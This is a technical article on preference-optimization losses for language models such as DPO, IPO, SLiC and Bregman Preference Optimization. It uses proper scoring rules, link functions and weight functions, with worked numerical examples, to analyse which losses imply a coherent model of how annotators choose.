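# Which Preference Optimization Losses Imply a Coherent Model of Human Choice

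## What does it mean for a preference loss to imply a model of human choice?

Preference optimization trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People pick one of two responses to the same prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the chosen ones more probable. It does this by minimising a loss, a formula that assigns a penalty to each recorded choice. Researchers have proposed many such formulas since 2023, most of them variations on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Some are based on an explicit hypothesis about how often people choose one response over another, and training with them fits that hypothesis to the data. Others have no such hypothesis, or have one that their designers never wrote down.

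The tools for distinguishing these cases predate language models. Meteorologists wanted to score probability forecasts of rain so that no forecaster could gain by misreporting their estimate. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first posing this problem in 1950. Preference losses raise the same problem, with annotators' choices as the outcome instead of the weather. After training, the model gives each response a score, and the scores of two responses may translate into a probability that people choose A over B. If they do, we can ask whether the loss is lowest when that probability is the true one.

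### Comparisons, rewards and the KL penalty

Each record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a mark showing which response the annotator chose. Nobody directly observes the choice probability η, which is the true rate at which annotators choose one given response over the other. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines η as an average over people, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response.

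As a running example, suppose a hundred annotators compare responses A and B to a single prompt, and 80 choose A and 20 choose B. If those hundred people are the whole population, η is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

In real datasets, annotators usually compare a given pair of responses only once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They contrast this with a public chatbot arena that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with each model in more than 26,000 on average. For the pair in the example, a training set would typically hold one record, either "A chosen" or "B chosen", so any estimate of 0.8 would have to come from what the model has learned about similar pairs.

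The older way of using such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a reward model, a network that gives each response a number r(x, y). Engineers fit those numbers to the recorded choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

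If two responses have equal rewards, each is chosen with probability one half. If one response's reward is higher by 1.386, it is chosen with probability 0.8, because e^1.386 is about 4 and the odds are four to one. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons between responses to one prompt cannot determine the overall level of the rewards for that prompt.

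With the reward model in hand, the engineers train the language model itself. In this literature the model is a policy π(y|x), a distribution over responses y for each prompt x, and training starts from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The aim is to maximise

average reward under π − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Without such a penalty, the policy tends to drift towards odd responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, and its responses become less varied.

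### How DPO does away with the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution on paper, and that one can use the solution to skip the reward model. The derivation is short enough to give whole. Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is then the sum over all responses of

π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

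Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and each term becomes

−β π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence from π to the expression π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), except that the expression does not sum to one over the responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective now equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π_opt. So the best policy is π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

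Next, turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

For a language model nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. But Z depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for A and for B, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π_opt(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π_opt(B)/π_ref(B)).

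The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. What remains is to put it into σ, write the policy in training where the unknown π_opt stood, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the annotator made. The result is the DPO loss, −log σ(z), with

z = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

The implicit reward of a response y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the margin z is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.10 each, and the policy in training gives them 0.20 and 0.05. Their implicit rewards are then ln 2 ≈ 0.693 and −ln 2 ≈ −0.693. If the annotator chose A, the margin is 1.386 and the loss is 0.223. If the annotator chose B, the margin is −1.386 and the loss is 1.609.

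### Link functions and proper losses

DPO's loss is a margin loss, written φ(z), because it depends on a comparison only through the margin z. A margin says nothing about human choice until a link function F converts it into a choice probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic curve σ, and a margin of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 80 per cent. In Thurstone's older model, F is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, and the same probability corresponds to a margin of 0.842. Any link function must satisfy F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so that the probabilities of choosing A and B add up to one. Terminology varies between fields, and Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, use "link" for the map from probabilities to scores and call F the "inverse link".

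Once a margin has been converted to a probability, a loss on probabilities can be applied to it. Suppose the true chance of A is η and the reported chance is q. A loss is proper if, for every η, no report has a lower expected loss than q = η. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

Three losses show the difference. Log loss is −ln q when the annotator chooses A and −ln(1 − q) when the annotator chooses B. Squared loss, which is Brier's, is (1 − q)² or q². Absolute error is simply 1 − q or q. With η at 0.8, each expected loss is 0.8 times its value when A wins plus 0.2 times its value when B wins:

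| Reported chance of A | Log loss | Squared loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.170 | 0.380 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Expected log loss and expected squared loss are both minimized when the reported probability q equals the true probability η. The expected squared loss is (q − η)² + η(1 − η), and only the first term depends on q. The expected log loss has slope (q − η)/(q(1 − q)) in q, which is zero only at q = η.

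Absolute error does not reward reporting the true probability, though it looks just as reasonable as a measure of distance. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, write its expected value as η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q. This is linear in q, so the minimum lies at 0 or 1. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the best report is 1 if η is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. In the example, where 80 per cent of annotators choose A, the expected loss is 0.8 − 0.6q, so the best report is that all of them do.

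Brehmer and Gneiting's treatment also shows why the word "strictly" matters. Misclassification error is 1 when the report falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 when it falls on the right side. When η is 0.8, the honest report of 0.8 has an expected error of 0.2, but so do reports of 0.51 and 0.99. The loss is proper because no report does better than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because other reports do equally well. A report that minimises it may therefore show only which side of one half η is on.

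A proper loss applied to a margin after a link function has turned the margin into a probability is a proper composite loss. DPO is one: log loss after the logistic curve. To see where it leads, let z stand for A's implicit reward minus B's, whoever won. The 80 records in which A won have margin z and the 20 in which B won have margin −z, so the average loss is

0.8 ln(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.2 ln(1 + e^z).

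The slope of the loss is σ(z) − 0.8, so the loss falls until σ(z) reaches 0.8 and rises afterwards. It is 0.693 at z = 0, 0.500 at z = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, and 0.649 at z = 3. The margin ln 4 is DPO's population minimiser for this pair, which is the margin that minimising the loss would produce with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit any margin.

Both conditions are idealisations. Azar and colleagues also use a preference of 0.8, to show what goes wrong when data are scarce. With three annotators instead of a large population, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three choose A, and in that case DPO's loss on those three records keeps falling however large z becomes. The population minimiser describes the result a loss favours with unlimited data, and a finite training run may produce a different one.

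### Three grades of coherence

In the strict sense, a loss implies a model of human choice when it is the negative log-likelihood of one, so that e^(−φ(z)) is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. DPO meets this definition because the probabilities of the two possible choices sum to one at every margin z. At z = 1.386, for example, they are 0.8 and 0.2. Log loss combined with the normal cumulative distribution function would also qualify, with Thurstone's model in place of Bradley and Terry's. We call these likelihood losses, and minimising one is maximum likelihood estimation.

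Now replace log loss with squared loss and keep the logistic curve, so that φ(z) = (1 − σ(z))². The same calculation gives 0.961 and 0.527, which add up to 1.488, but at z = 0 the sum is 1.558. Because the sum changes with z, no constant factor turns these numbers into probabilities, and the loss is not the negative log-likelihood of any choice model. Its population minimiser is still ln 4, as for DPO, because squared loss is strictly proper. Applying the logistic function to that minimiser recovers the true rate of 80 per cent. Such a loss is called probability-recovering. It still has an implied choice model, namely the link function under which its minimiser reproduces the true rates.

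With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, nothing is lost between these two grades. Waghmare and Ziegel describe properness as the population counterpart of consistency, which means that an estimate converges to the truth as data accumulate. They add that strictly proper losses behave differently from one another in finite samples and can rank imperfect models differently even with infinite data. The choice between log loss and squared loss therefore matters when no setting of the assumed model reproduces η, which is usually the case in practice.

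The remaining grade, order-only losses, is weaker. The sign of the best margin shows which response most annotators prefer, but its size doesn't show how many of them do. Passing absolute error through the logistic curve, for instance, gives φ(z) = 1 − σ(z). The expected loss in the example is then 0.8 − 0.6σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows. The same happens with a majority of 51 per cent, only more slowly. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), has a finite minimiser, but for a single pair it is a margin of 1 for any majority short of unanimity.

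| Grade | Example φ(z) | Best margin, η = 0.51 | Best margin, η = 0.80 | Best margin, η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −ln σ(z) | 0.040 | 1.386 | 4.595 |
| Probability-recovering | (1 − σ(z))² | 0.040 | 1.386 | 4.595 |
| Order-only | 1 − σ(z) | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

A loss can also miss all three. The loss z² has its minimum at a margin of zero whatever people choose.

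The weakest grade corresponds to what statisticians call classification calibration. Reid and Williamson proved that a loss on probabilities is strictly proper if and only if, for every threshold c between 0 and 1, the best report always falls on the same side of c as η does. An order-only loss has this guarantee at one half but may lack it at every other threshold, so it can establish that most annotators prefer A but not that three quarters of them do.

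For some purposes, a reward only needs to rank responses correctly. If an engineer samples several responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 10 and 1,000. Sun and colleagues argue from this that the Bradley–Terry model is not compulsory. In their view, a reward that is right up to an increasing transformation suffices for picking good outputs, and estimating calibrated probabilities as well is potentially a harder problem than the task requires. Their argument assumes that annotators are more likely to pick the truly better response as the gap in quality widens. This is a mild assumption, which the logistic curve, the normal curve and many others satisfy.

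The argument is weaker where the size of the reward affects the result, as it does in the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy weights each response by e^(r/β). With β at 1, a reward gap of 1.386 multiplies the odds of A against B by 4, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by 148, although both gaps put A first. A direct loss has no separate step that only picks the top score, because the margin is already expressed in terms of the policy's probabilities. An order-only loss moves the policy towards the majority's choice, which may be all that a developer wants. How far the policy moves depends on the shape of the loss and the length of training, not on the annotators.

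### From policy to margin, from margin to choice

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits DPO into a formula that ties rewards to the policy, a choice model that turns rewards into probabilities, and a proper loss on those probabilities. The choice model and the proper loss form the half of a direct loss that goes from margin to choice probability, and the three grades apply to that half. The implicit reward formula forms the other half, which goes from policy to margin. In DPO, this formula comes from the KL-penalised objective and has nothing to do with annotators.

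Either half can fail while the other holds. If we keep DPO's implicit reward but replace log loss with absolute error, the margins are still differences of rewards in the KL-penalised sense, but they no longer reveal η. The opposite happens with SimPO, a later method that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. SimPO computes the implicit reward as a response's log probability divided by its length, with no reference policy, and subtracts a constant from the margin before applying the logistic curve and log loss. Even when that constant is zero, which makes the choice model plain Bradley–Terry, the trained policy is generally not the one the KL-penalised objective would select for the same rewards.

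A correct choice model also does not determine by itself what the policy will do. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.01 and B a probability of 0.10, and DPO reaches its population minimiser exactly. The implicit rewards then differ by ln 4, which correctly encodes the annotators' preference. With β at 1, this margin multiplies the odds of A against B by four, from 1:10 to 4:10, so the policy still produces B two and a half times as often as A. With β at 0.1, the same margin multiplies the odds by 4 to the tenth power, a little over a million, and B almost disappears.

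## How is the implied choice model read off a loss?

DPO derives its loss from a link function, the logistic curve. Many later losses are given only as a formula φ(z), without a link function. A short calculation either recovers the link function from the formula or shows that none exists.

As before, let z be A's implicit reward minus B's. If annotators choose A at the rate η, the expected loss is

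ηφ(z) + (1 − η)φ(−z).

Write φ′ for the slope of φ. The slope of the expected loss is then ηφ′(z) − (1 − η)φ′(−z), and it is zero at the best margin. Rearranging gives

η/(1 − η) = φ′(−z)/φ′(z).

The odds that annotators choose A therefore equal the ratio of the loss's slopes at two opposite margins. Solving for η gives the implied link function:

F(z) = φ′(−z) / (φ′(−z) + φ′(z)).

Reid and Williamson derive this formula as a corollary of a more general result about composite losses. Buzas (2023) derives the same condition in terms of odds in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*. The calculation does not use preference data.

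A zero slope could also mark a maximum, so the argument needs one more step. Let S(z) stand for −(φ′(z) + φ′(−z)), which is positive when the loss falls as the margin grows. Substituting F into the slope of the expected loss turns it into

S(z) (F(z) − η).

If S is positive and F is increasing, the expected loss falls while F(z) is below η and rises once F(z) is above η, so its only minimum is where F(z) = η. The test therefore succeeds when F increases with the margin and stays between 0 and 1. The symmetry F(−z) = 1 − F(z) always holds, because swapping z and −z in the formula for F swaps the two slopes.

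The squared loss (1 − z)² shows why the range matters. Its link is F(z) = (1 + z)/2, which is a probability only when the margin z is between −1 and 1. When z is greater than 1, the loss rises again and F(z) exceeds 1.

### The logistic and exponential losses

For DPO's loss, φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), the slope at z is −σ(−z) and the slope at −z is −σ(z). These slopes sum to −1, so F(z) = σ(z), which is the Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.8, the best margin is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, as before.

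The exponential loss, φ(z) = e^(−z), comes from boosting, a method that builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones. Its slopes are −e^(−z) and −e^z, and the formula gives

F(z) = e^z/(e^z + e^(−z)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2z)) = σ(2z).

The exponential loss e^(−z) implies the choice model σ(2z), a logistic curve twice as steep as DPO's. With η at 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8e^(−z) + 0.2e^z. It equals 1.0 at z = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.8 at z = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and returns to 1.0 at z ≈ 1.386, the margin that minimizes DPO's expected loss. At z = ln 2, σ(2z) equals 0.8, which matches η.

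Someone who assumed that every preference loss goes with the logistic curve would compute σ(0.693) ≈ 0.667 and conclude that two thirds of annotators prefer A. With a true rate of 0.99, the same mistake gives 0.909. Both estimates identify the majority correctly but get its size wrong. Reid and Williamson conclude that interpreting the scores of a margin loss through any link other than its own is inconsistent. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) builds this into its definition of "proper composite", which applies to a loss and a link together.

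The factor of two also affects the policy. For the same β, the exponential loss gives half of DPO's reward gap, so its population minimiser is the policy that DPO would reach with β doubled. A developer who swaps one loss for the other and keeps β fixed unintentionally strengthens the pull towards the reference policy.

### Flat stretches and failures

Reid and Williamson note that the link may not be unique where the loss has flat stretches. If φ is flat at both z and −z, the formula gives 0/0 and any value of F is allowed. If φ is flat at z only, F(z) is 1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is an example of the second case. Its F is one half for every margin between −1 and 1 and then jumps to 1, so every majority short of unanimity gets the same margin.

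Symmetric losses, for which φ(z) + φ(−z) is constant, do not imply a usable choice model. Differentiating that condition gives φ′(z) = φ′(−z), so F equals one half everywhere. One example is 1 − σ(z), the absolute error after applying the logistic function. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, recommend such losses because mislabelled records do not change which reward function has the lowest expected loss. If annotators mark the wrong response in one record out of ten, at random, the observed rate for A drops from 0.80 to 0.74, and a strictly proper loss reproduces 0.74. A symmetric loss still leads to the same ranking, but it cannot recover 0.80 even from clean records.

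One cannot judge these cases by looking at a graph. Let Φ be the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, and compare three losses that all slope gently downwards:

- −ln Φ(z) has the link Φ(z), which is Thurstone's model.
- 1 − Φ(z + ½) has the link σ(z), which is Bradley–Terry.
- 1 − Φ(z) is symmetric and has no usable link.

Buzas introduces the middle loss as "Gaussian loss" and notes that it degenerates without the shift. Its slope at −z divided by its slope at z equals the normal density at z − ½ divided by the density at z + ½, which is e^z.

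### The weight function

Besides its link, a proper composite loss contains a proper loss on probabilities, and a single function describes the whole shape of that loss.

Let ℓ₁(q) be the loss for a reported probability q when the annotator chose A, and ℓ₀(q) the loss when the annotator chose B. These are the partial losses. Properness requires the expected loss ηℓ₁(q) + (1 − η)ℓ₀(q) to have zero slope at q = η, whatever η is. For differentiable losses, this holds with a minimum in the right place if and only if

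−ℓ₁′(q)/(1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q)/q = w(q)

for some function w that is never negative. Reid and Williamson credit the result to Shuford and colleagues and call w the weight function.

Under this equation, one partial loss determines the other. If a designer chooses −ln q for the case in which A wins, then w(q) must be 1/(q(1 − q)), the slope of ℓ₀ must be 1/(1 − q), and ℓ₀ must be −ln(1 − q), up to a constant. Absolute error does not satisfy the equation, because its partial losses would require w(q) to be both 1/(1 − q) and 1/q. In a composite loss, a designer can choose the link and one partial loss and let properness determine the other partial loss. Zhou and colleagues use this freedom to pair losses with links other than the losses' own.

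Savage's 1971 characterisation describes the same structure geometrically. Let L(η) be the lowest expected loss any report can achieve when the true rate is η. For squared loss this is η(1 − η), and for log loss it is the entropy of the choice. For a fixed report q, the expected loss is a straight line in η. Savage showed that a loss is proper exactly when L is concave and the line for each q is the tangent to L at η = q. An honest report therefore has expected loss L(η), and the expected loss of any other report lies above the curve, on the tangent at q.

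The vertical gap between the tangent and the curve is the extra expected loss from misreporting. With squared loss, the tangent at q = 0.5 is horizontal at 0.25 and the curve at η = 0.8 is at 0.16, so reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8 adds 0.09, or (0.8 − 0.5)², to the expected loss. This kind of gap is called a Bregman divergence.

How fast the gap opens depends on how sharply L bends, and w(q) is precisely that bend, −L″(q). A small error δ in the reported probability costs about ½w(η)δ². The table compares two errors of two percentage points each:

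| Loss on probabilities | Weight w(q) | Extra loss for reporting 0.50 when η = 0.52 | Extra loss for reporting 0.97 when η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Log | 1/(q(1 − q)) | 0.0008 | 0.0092 |
| Exponential, via its own link | ½(q(1 − q))^(−3/2) | 0.0008 | 0.0320 |

Squared loss penalizes the two errors equally. Log loss penalizes the error near unanimity over 11 times as much as the one near an even split, and exponential loss penalizes it 40 times as much.

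*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) offers another way to think about w. Imagine someone who acts on A only if at least a share c of annotators prefer it. If the reported probability is on the wrong side of c, this person makes the wrong decision and incurs a penalty of 1 − c if the annotator chose A, or c if the annotator chose B. Under mild conditions, every proper loss is a sum of these penalties over all thresholds c, each multiplied by w(c). Log loss gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Misclassification error puts all its weight on one half, so it reveals only which option the majority prefers. The choice of weight therefore depends on how the probabilities will be used. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026), for example, fits the loss to the needs of causal inference.

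### Many losses, one choice model

Putting the ingredients together gives the slope of any differentiable proper composite margin loss:

φ′(z) = −(1 − F(z)) · w(F(z)) · F′(z).

For a margin loss, w must be symmetric, so w(F(z)) has the same value at z and −z. F′(z) does too. Both cancel when the test divides one slope by the other, leaving F(z)/(1 − F(z)), the odds under the link. The implied choice model therefore depends only on the link F, not on the weight function w.

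Buzas proves a converse that is useful for building new losses. Multiplying the slope of −ln F(z) by any non-negative function that takes the same value at z and −z, then integrating, gives a loss with the link F. Every differentiable, non-increasing margin loss with that link can be built this way. Bradley–Terry therefore has infinitely many losses. They include DPO's loss; the exponential loss at half the margin, e^(−z/2); and squared loss on the logistic probability, (1 − σ(z))², which is called Savage loss in the classification literature.

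### Bregman Preference Optimization

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, arrive at a family of such losses by a route that never mentions links. They begin with two ratios. The data ratio is the probability that annotators would choose the rejected response divided by the probability that they would choose the chosen one. In the running example, for a record in which A won, it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model ratio is the corresponding quantity computed from the policy,

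R = [π(rejected) π_ref(chosen) / (π(chosen) π_ref(rejected))]^β,

which is simply e^(−z). At DPO's population minimiser the two ratios agree, since e^(−ln 4) = 0.25. Kim and colleagues therefore treat training as the task of matching R to the data ratio.

To measure the mismatch they take a strictly convex function h and use its Bregman divergence,

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R),

averaged over the records. It is zero only when the ratios are equal. But nobody can evaluate it, because a record shows which response won and does not show R_data.

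The way out is that R_data meets the policy in only one term, h′(R)R_data, and meets it linearly. Records in which A won occur at the rate η. Multiplying η by the data ratio (1 − η)/η leaves 1 − η, which is the rate of records in which B won. An average weighted by the unknown ratio is thus an ordinary average over the opposite records, and reversing a record changes R to 1/R. Replacing h′(R)R_data by h′(1/R), and dropping the part that does not involve the policy, leaves a loss that anyone can compute:

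h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

This is Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO). One choice of h returns DPO's loss. Another, h(R) = R ln R − R, has the derivative ln R, and the formula collapses to R + ln R. In terms of the margin,

φ(z) = e^(−z) − z.

The resemblance to Bradley–Terry is not obvious, so the test is worth running. The slopes are −(1 + e^(−z)) at z and −(1 + e^z) at −z. Then

F(z) = (1 + e^z) / (2 + e^z + e^(−z)).

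The denominator factorises as (1 + e^z)(1 + e^(−z)), and cancelling leaves 1/(1 + e^(−z)) = σ(z), so the loss implies exactly the Bradley–Terry model. For example, at η = 0.8 the slope of the expected loss is 0.2e^z − 0.8e^(−z) − 0.6. At e^z = 4, where σ(z) = 0.8, this is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.

The same holds for every admissible h. Kim and colleagues give the slope of the loss with respect to R as h″(R)R + h″(1/R)/R². Converting this to a slope in z and dividing its value at −z by its value at z gives 1/R = e^z. They also prove that, with enough capacity, every loss in the family leads to the policy that minimises DPO's loss. The benchmark gains they report over DPO therefore cannot come from a different model of how annotators choose.

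The members differ in their weight functions. For e^(−z) − z the weight is 1/(q(1 − q))², so the error near unanimity in the earlier table counts about 140 times as much as the one near an even split. Kim and colleagues also propose a scaled family with a setting λ. At λ = −0.5, the value they use for summarisation, the loss reduces to e^(−z/2), the exponential loss at half the margin.

In their dialogue experiments, they altered the losses slightly by not letting R fall below 0.01, because small values of R sometimes produced very large gradients during training. The loss is then flat for margins above ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the point at which σ(z) is 0.99. Every majority of 99 per cent or more therefore has the same best margin, and the Bradley–Terry reading holds only for smaller majorities.

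### Only one of them is the likelihood

Among the losses that share a link F, only −ln F(z) is the negative log-likelihood of the choice model, up to an added constant. Any loss −ln G(z), with G a link function, passes the test with F = G, so two different likelihoods cannot have the same link. The loss e^(−z) − z is not a negative log-likelihood, because at a margin of 1.386 it equals −1.136, which would require an impossible probability of e^(1.136), or about 3.1.

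The distinction matters when one set of parameters must fit many pairs, as in a language model. Buzas shows that if the choice model is correct, the likelihood's weighting is statistically efficient, meaning it gives the most precise estimates from a large sample.

To get a sense of the size of the effect, suppose Bradley–Terry holds and the margin is θ in half of the comparisons and 4θ in the other half, where θ is unknown and has a true value of 1. Large-sample theory then gives the number of comparisons each loss needs to estimate θ as precisely as DPO's loss does with 1,000.

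| Loss φ(z) | Link | Best margin, η = 0.8 | Convex in z | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + e^(−z)), DPO | σ(z) | 1.386 | yes | 1,000 |
| e^(−z/2) | σ(z) | 1.386 | yes | about 1,230 |
| e^(−z) − z | σ(z) | 1.386 | yes | about 1,510 |
| e^(−2z) − 2e^z | σ(z) | 1.386 | no | about 1,690 |
| (1 − σ(z))² | σ(z) | 1.386 | no | about 1,930 |

The fourth loss is another member of the BPO family. The efficiency ranking of the alternative losses depends on the margins in the example, but none can be more efficient than maximum likelihood in large samples if Bradley–Terry is true. If it is false, efficiency is no longer enough to choose a loss, and the weight function determines which pairs the model fits well and which it fits poorly.

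### What convexity adds

Convexity in the margin affects how easily an optimiser can find a loss's minimum, not whether the loss implies choice probabilities. Two of the losses in the table are not convex yet imply Bradley–Terry, while the hinge loss is convex and implies no choice probabilities.

Reid and Williamson show that, for a single pair, the slope of the expected loss changes sign only once under any proper composite loss with an invertible, differentiable link, so there is a single minimum. The sum over several pairs can have more than one. Suppose annotators split evenly on two pairs, but the model can only produce the margins θ + 5 and θ − 5. With the loss (1 − σ(z))², the total excess loss has minima of about 0.25 near θ = −5 and θ = 5, and rises to 0.49 between them at θ = 0. An optimiser will settle in the nearer minimum and fit one pair at the expense of the other. DPO's loss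 is convex, so its total has a single minimum at θ = 0, where the model is equally wrong on both pairs.

Choosing the link so that the slope of its inverse equals the weight function always produces a convex loss. Statisticians call this the canonical link. For log loss, the weight function is 1/(q(1 − q)), and the inverse link with that slope is ln(q/(1 − q)). The canonical link is therefore the logistic curve, which DPO pairs with log loss. The factor S(z) is then 1 at every margin, so the slope of DPO's expected loss is σ(z) − η.

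These guarantees apply to the margin, and they carry over to a model's parameters when the margin is a linear function of them. A language model's margin is not linear in its parameters, so even DPO's loss is not convex in them. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop convexity from their framework and require only that the loss be strictly monotone. Convexity also prevents a proper loss from being robust to randomly mislabelled records, as Reid and Williamson prove.

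## What do the common losses say about how people choose?

DPO, IPO and SLiC were derived in separate papers, but *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that they differ in a single function. All three start from the same margin, a difference of log ratios, to which DPO applies a logistic loss, IPO a squared loss and SLiC a hinge loss. A developer can swap one loss for another without changing anything else, but a given margin then corresponds to a different size of majority, and under SLiC it hardly corresponds to any particular size.

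The slope test shows what each loss implies about how people choose. DPO is the baseline for comparison. Its best margin is 1.386 when 80 per cent of annotators choose A, and it has no finite best margin when all of them do.

### IPO's straight line

Let h be the log ratio log(π/π_ref) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that DPO's margin is βh. IPO, short for identity preference optimization, is the alternative to DPO that Azar and colleagues proposed. It minimises

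(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ has the role that β has in DPO. The slope is 2h − 1/τ at h and −2h − 1/τ at −h. The two add up to −2/τ, so the test gives

F = (2h + 1/τ)/(2/τ) = 1/2 + τh.

The implied link is a straight line, and it gives a probability only while h lies between −1/(2τ) and 1/(2τ).

To put IPO on DPO's scale, take z = τh as the margin. Then F(z) = 1/2 + z, and the best margin is simply η − 1/2. That is 0.01, 0.30 and 0.49 for majorities of 51, 80 and 99 per cent, and 0.50 for unanimity. (Tang and colleagues write the loss as (z − 1)², which only doubles the scale.)

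Apart from a constant factor, the loss is now (z − 1/2)². If q = 1/2 + z is the reported probability, this equals (1 − q)², which is Brier's squared loss. So IPO is a proper composite loss that combines squared loss with a linear link. For a single pair of responses, it recovers η just as DPO does.

The two links differ in how people's choices change as the reward gap widens. Under the logistic link, a few annotators still choose the worse response however wide the gap. Under the linear link, each 0.1 increase in the gap leads another ten per cent of annotators to choose the better response, until all of them do at a gap of 0.5.

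This can produce impossible probabilities with as few as three responses. Margins are differences of implicit rewards, so they add. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators choose A over B and 80 per cent choose B over C. IPO's margin is then 0.3 for each pair, so the margin between A and C must be 0.6, and the line predicts that 110 per cent choose A over C. Under Bradley–Terry, each pair has a margin of 1.386, and the sum gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

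### IPO's average win rate

Azar and colleagues did not present IPO as a choice model, and their own reading of it avoids the problem. They start from a family of objectives called ΨPO. Let μ be the distribution that the responses in the dataset come from, and p(y, y′) the rate at which annotators choose y over y′. The aim is to maximise

average of Ψ(p(y, y′)) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with y drawn from the policy, y′ drawn from μ, and Ψ any function that never decreases. This is the familiar KL-penalised objective with a particular reward, namely g(y), the average of Ψ(p(y, y′)) over opponents y′. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(g(y)/τ) and rescales.

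The choice of Ψ determines the method. Suppose Ψ(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and Bradley–Terry holds. Then Ψ(p(y, y′)) is r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for. IPO is named for its choice of Ψ, the identity. Its reward is the response's average win rate w(y), the chance that an annotator prefers y to a random response from μ.

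It isn't obvious that the squared loss on individual records leads there. Write s(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h is s(winner) − s(loser). Expanding the square gives

h² − h/τ + constant.

Now average over pairs drawn independently from μ. The first term becomes twice the variance of s. In the second, a response adds s(y) each time it wins and subtracts s(y) each time it loses, so the average of h is twice the average of s(y)(2w(y) − 1). Setting the slope with respect to each s(y) to zero gives

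s(y) − average of s = (w(y) − 1/2)/τ.

The best h for any two responses is therefore the difference in their average win rates, divided by τ. The derivation uses no link function. It works because the annotators' choices enter the loss only through a term that is linear in s, and summing linear terms over opponents gives an average. Azar and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if μ and the reference policy cover the same responses.

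The two readings agree when there are only two responses, but they can differ when there are more. In the three-response example, suppose that 90 per cent choose A over C. If a response counts as winning half the time against itself and μ weights all three equally, the average win rates are 0.733 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.267 for C. The margin between A and B is then 0.233, which the straight line converts to 73 per cent preferring A to B, when the actual figure is 80 per cent. The margin also depends on which other responses are in the data, since removing C returns it to 0.3. IPO's margins are still correct as differences in win rate, but they no longer encode each pair's choice probability.

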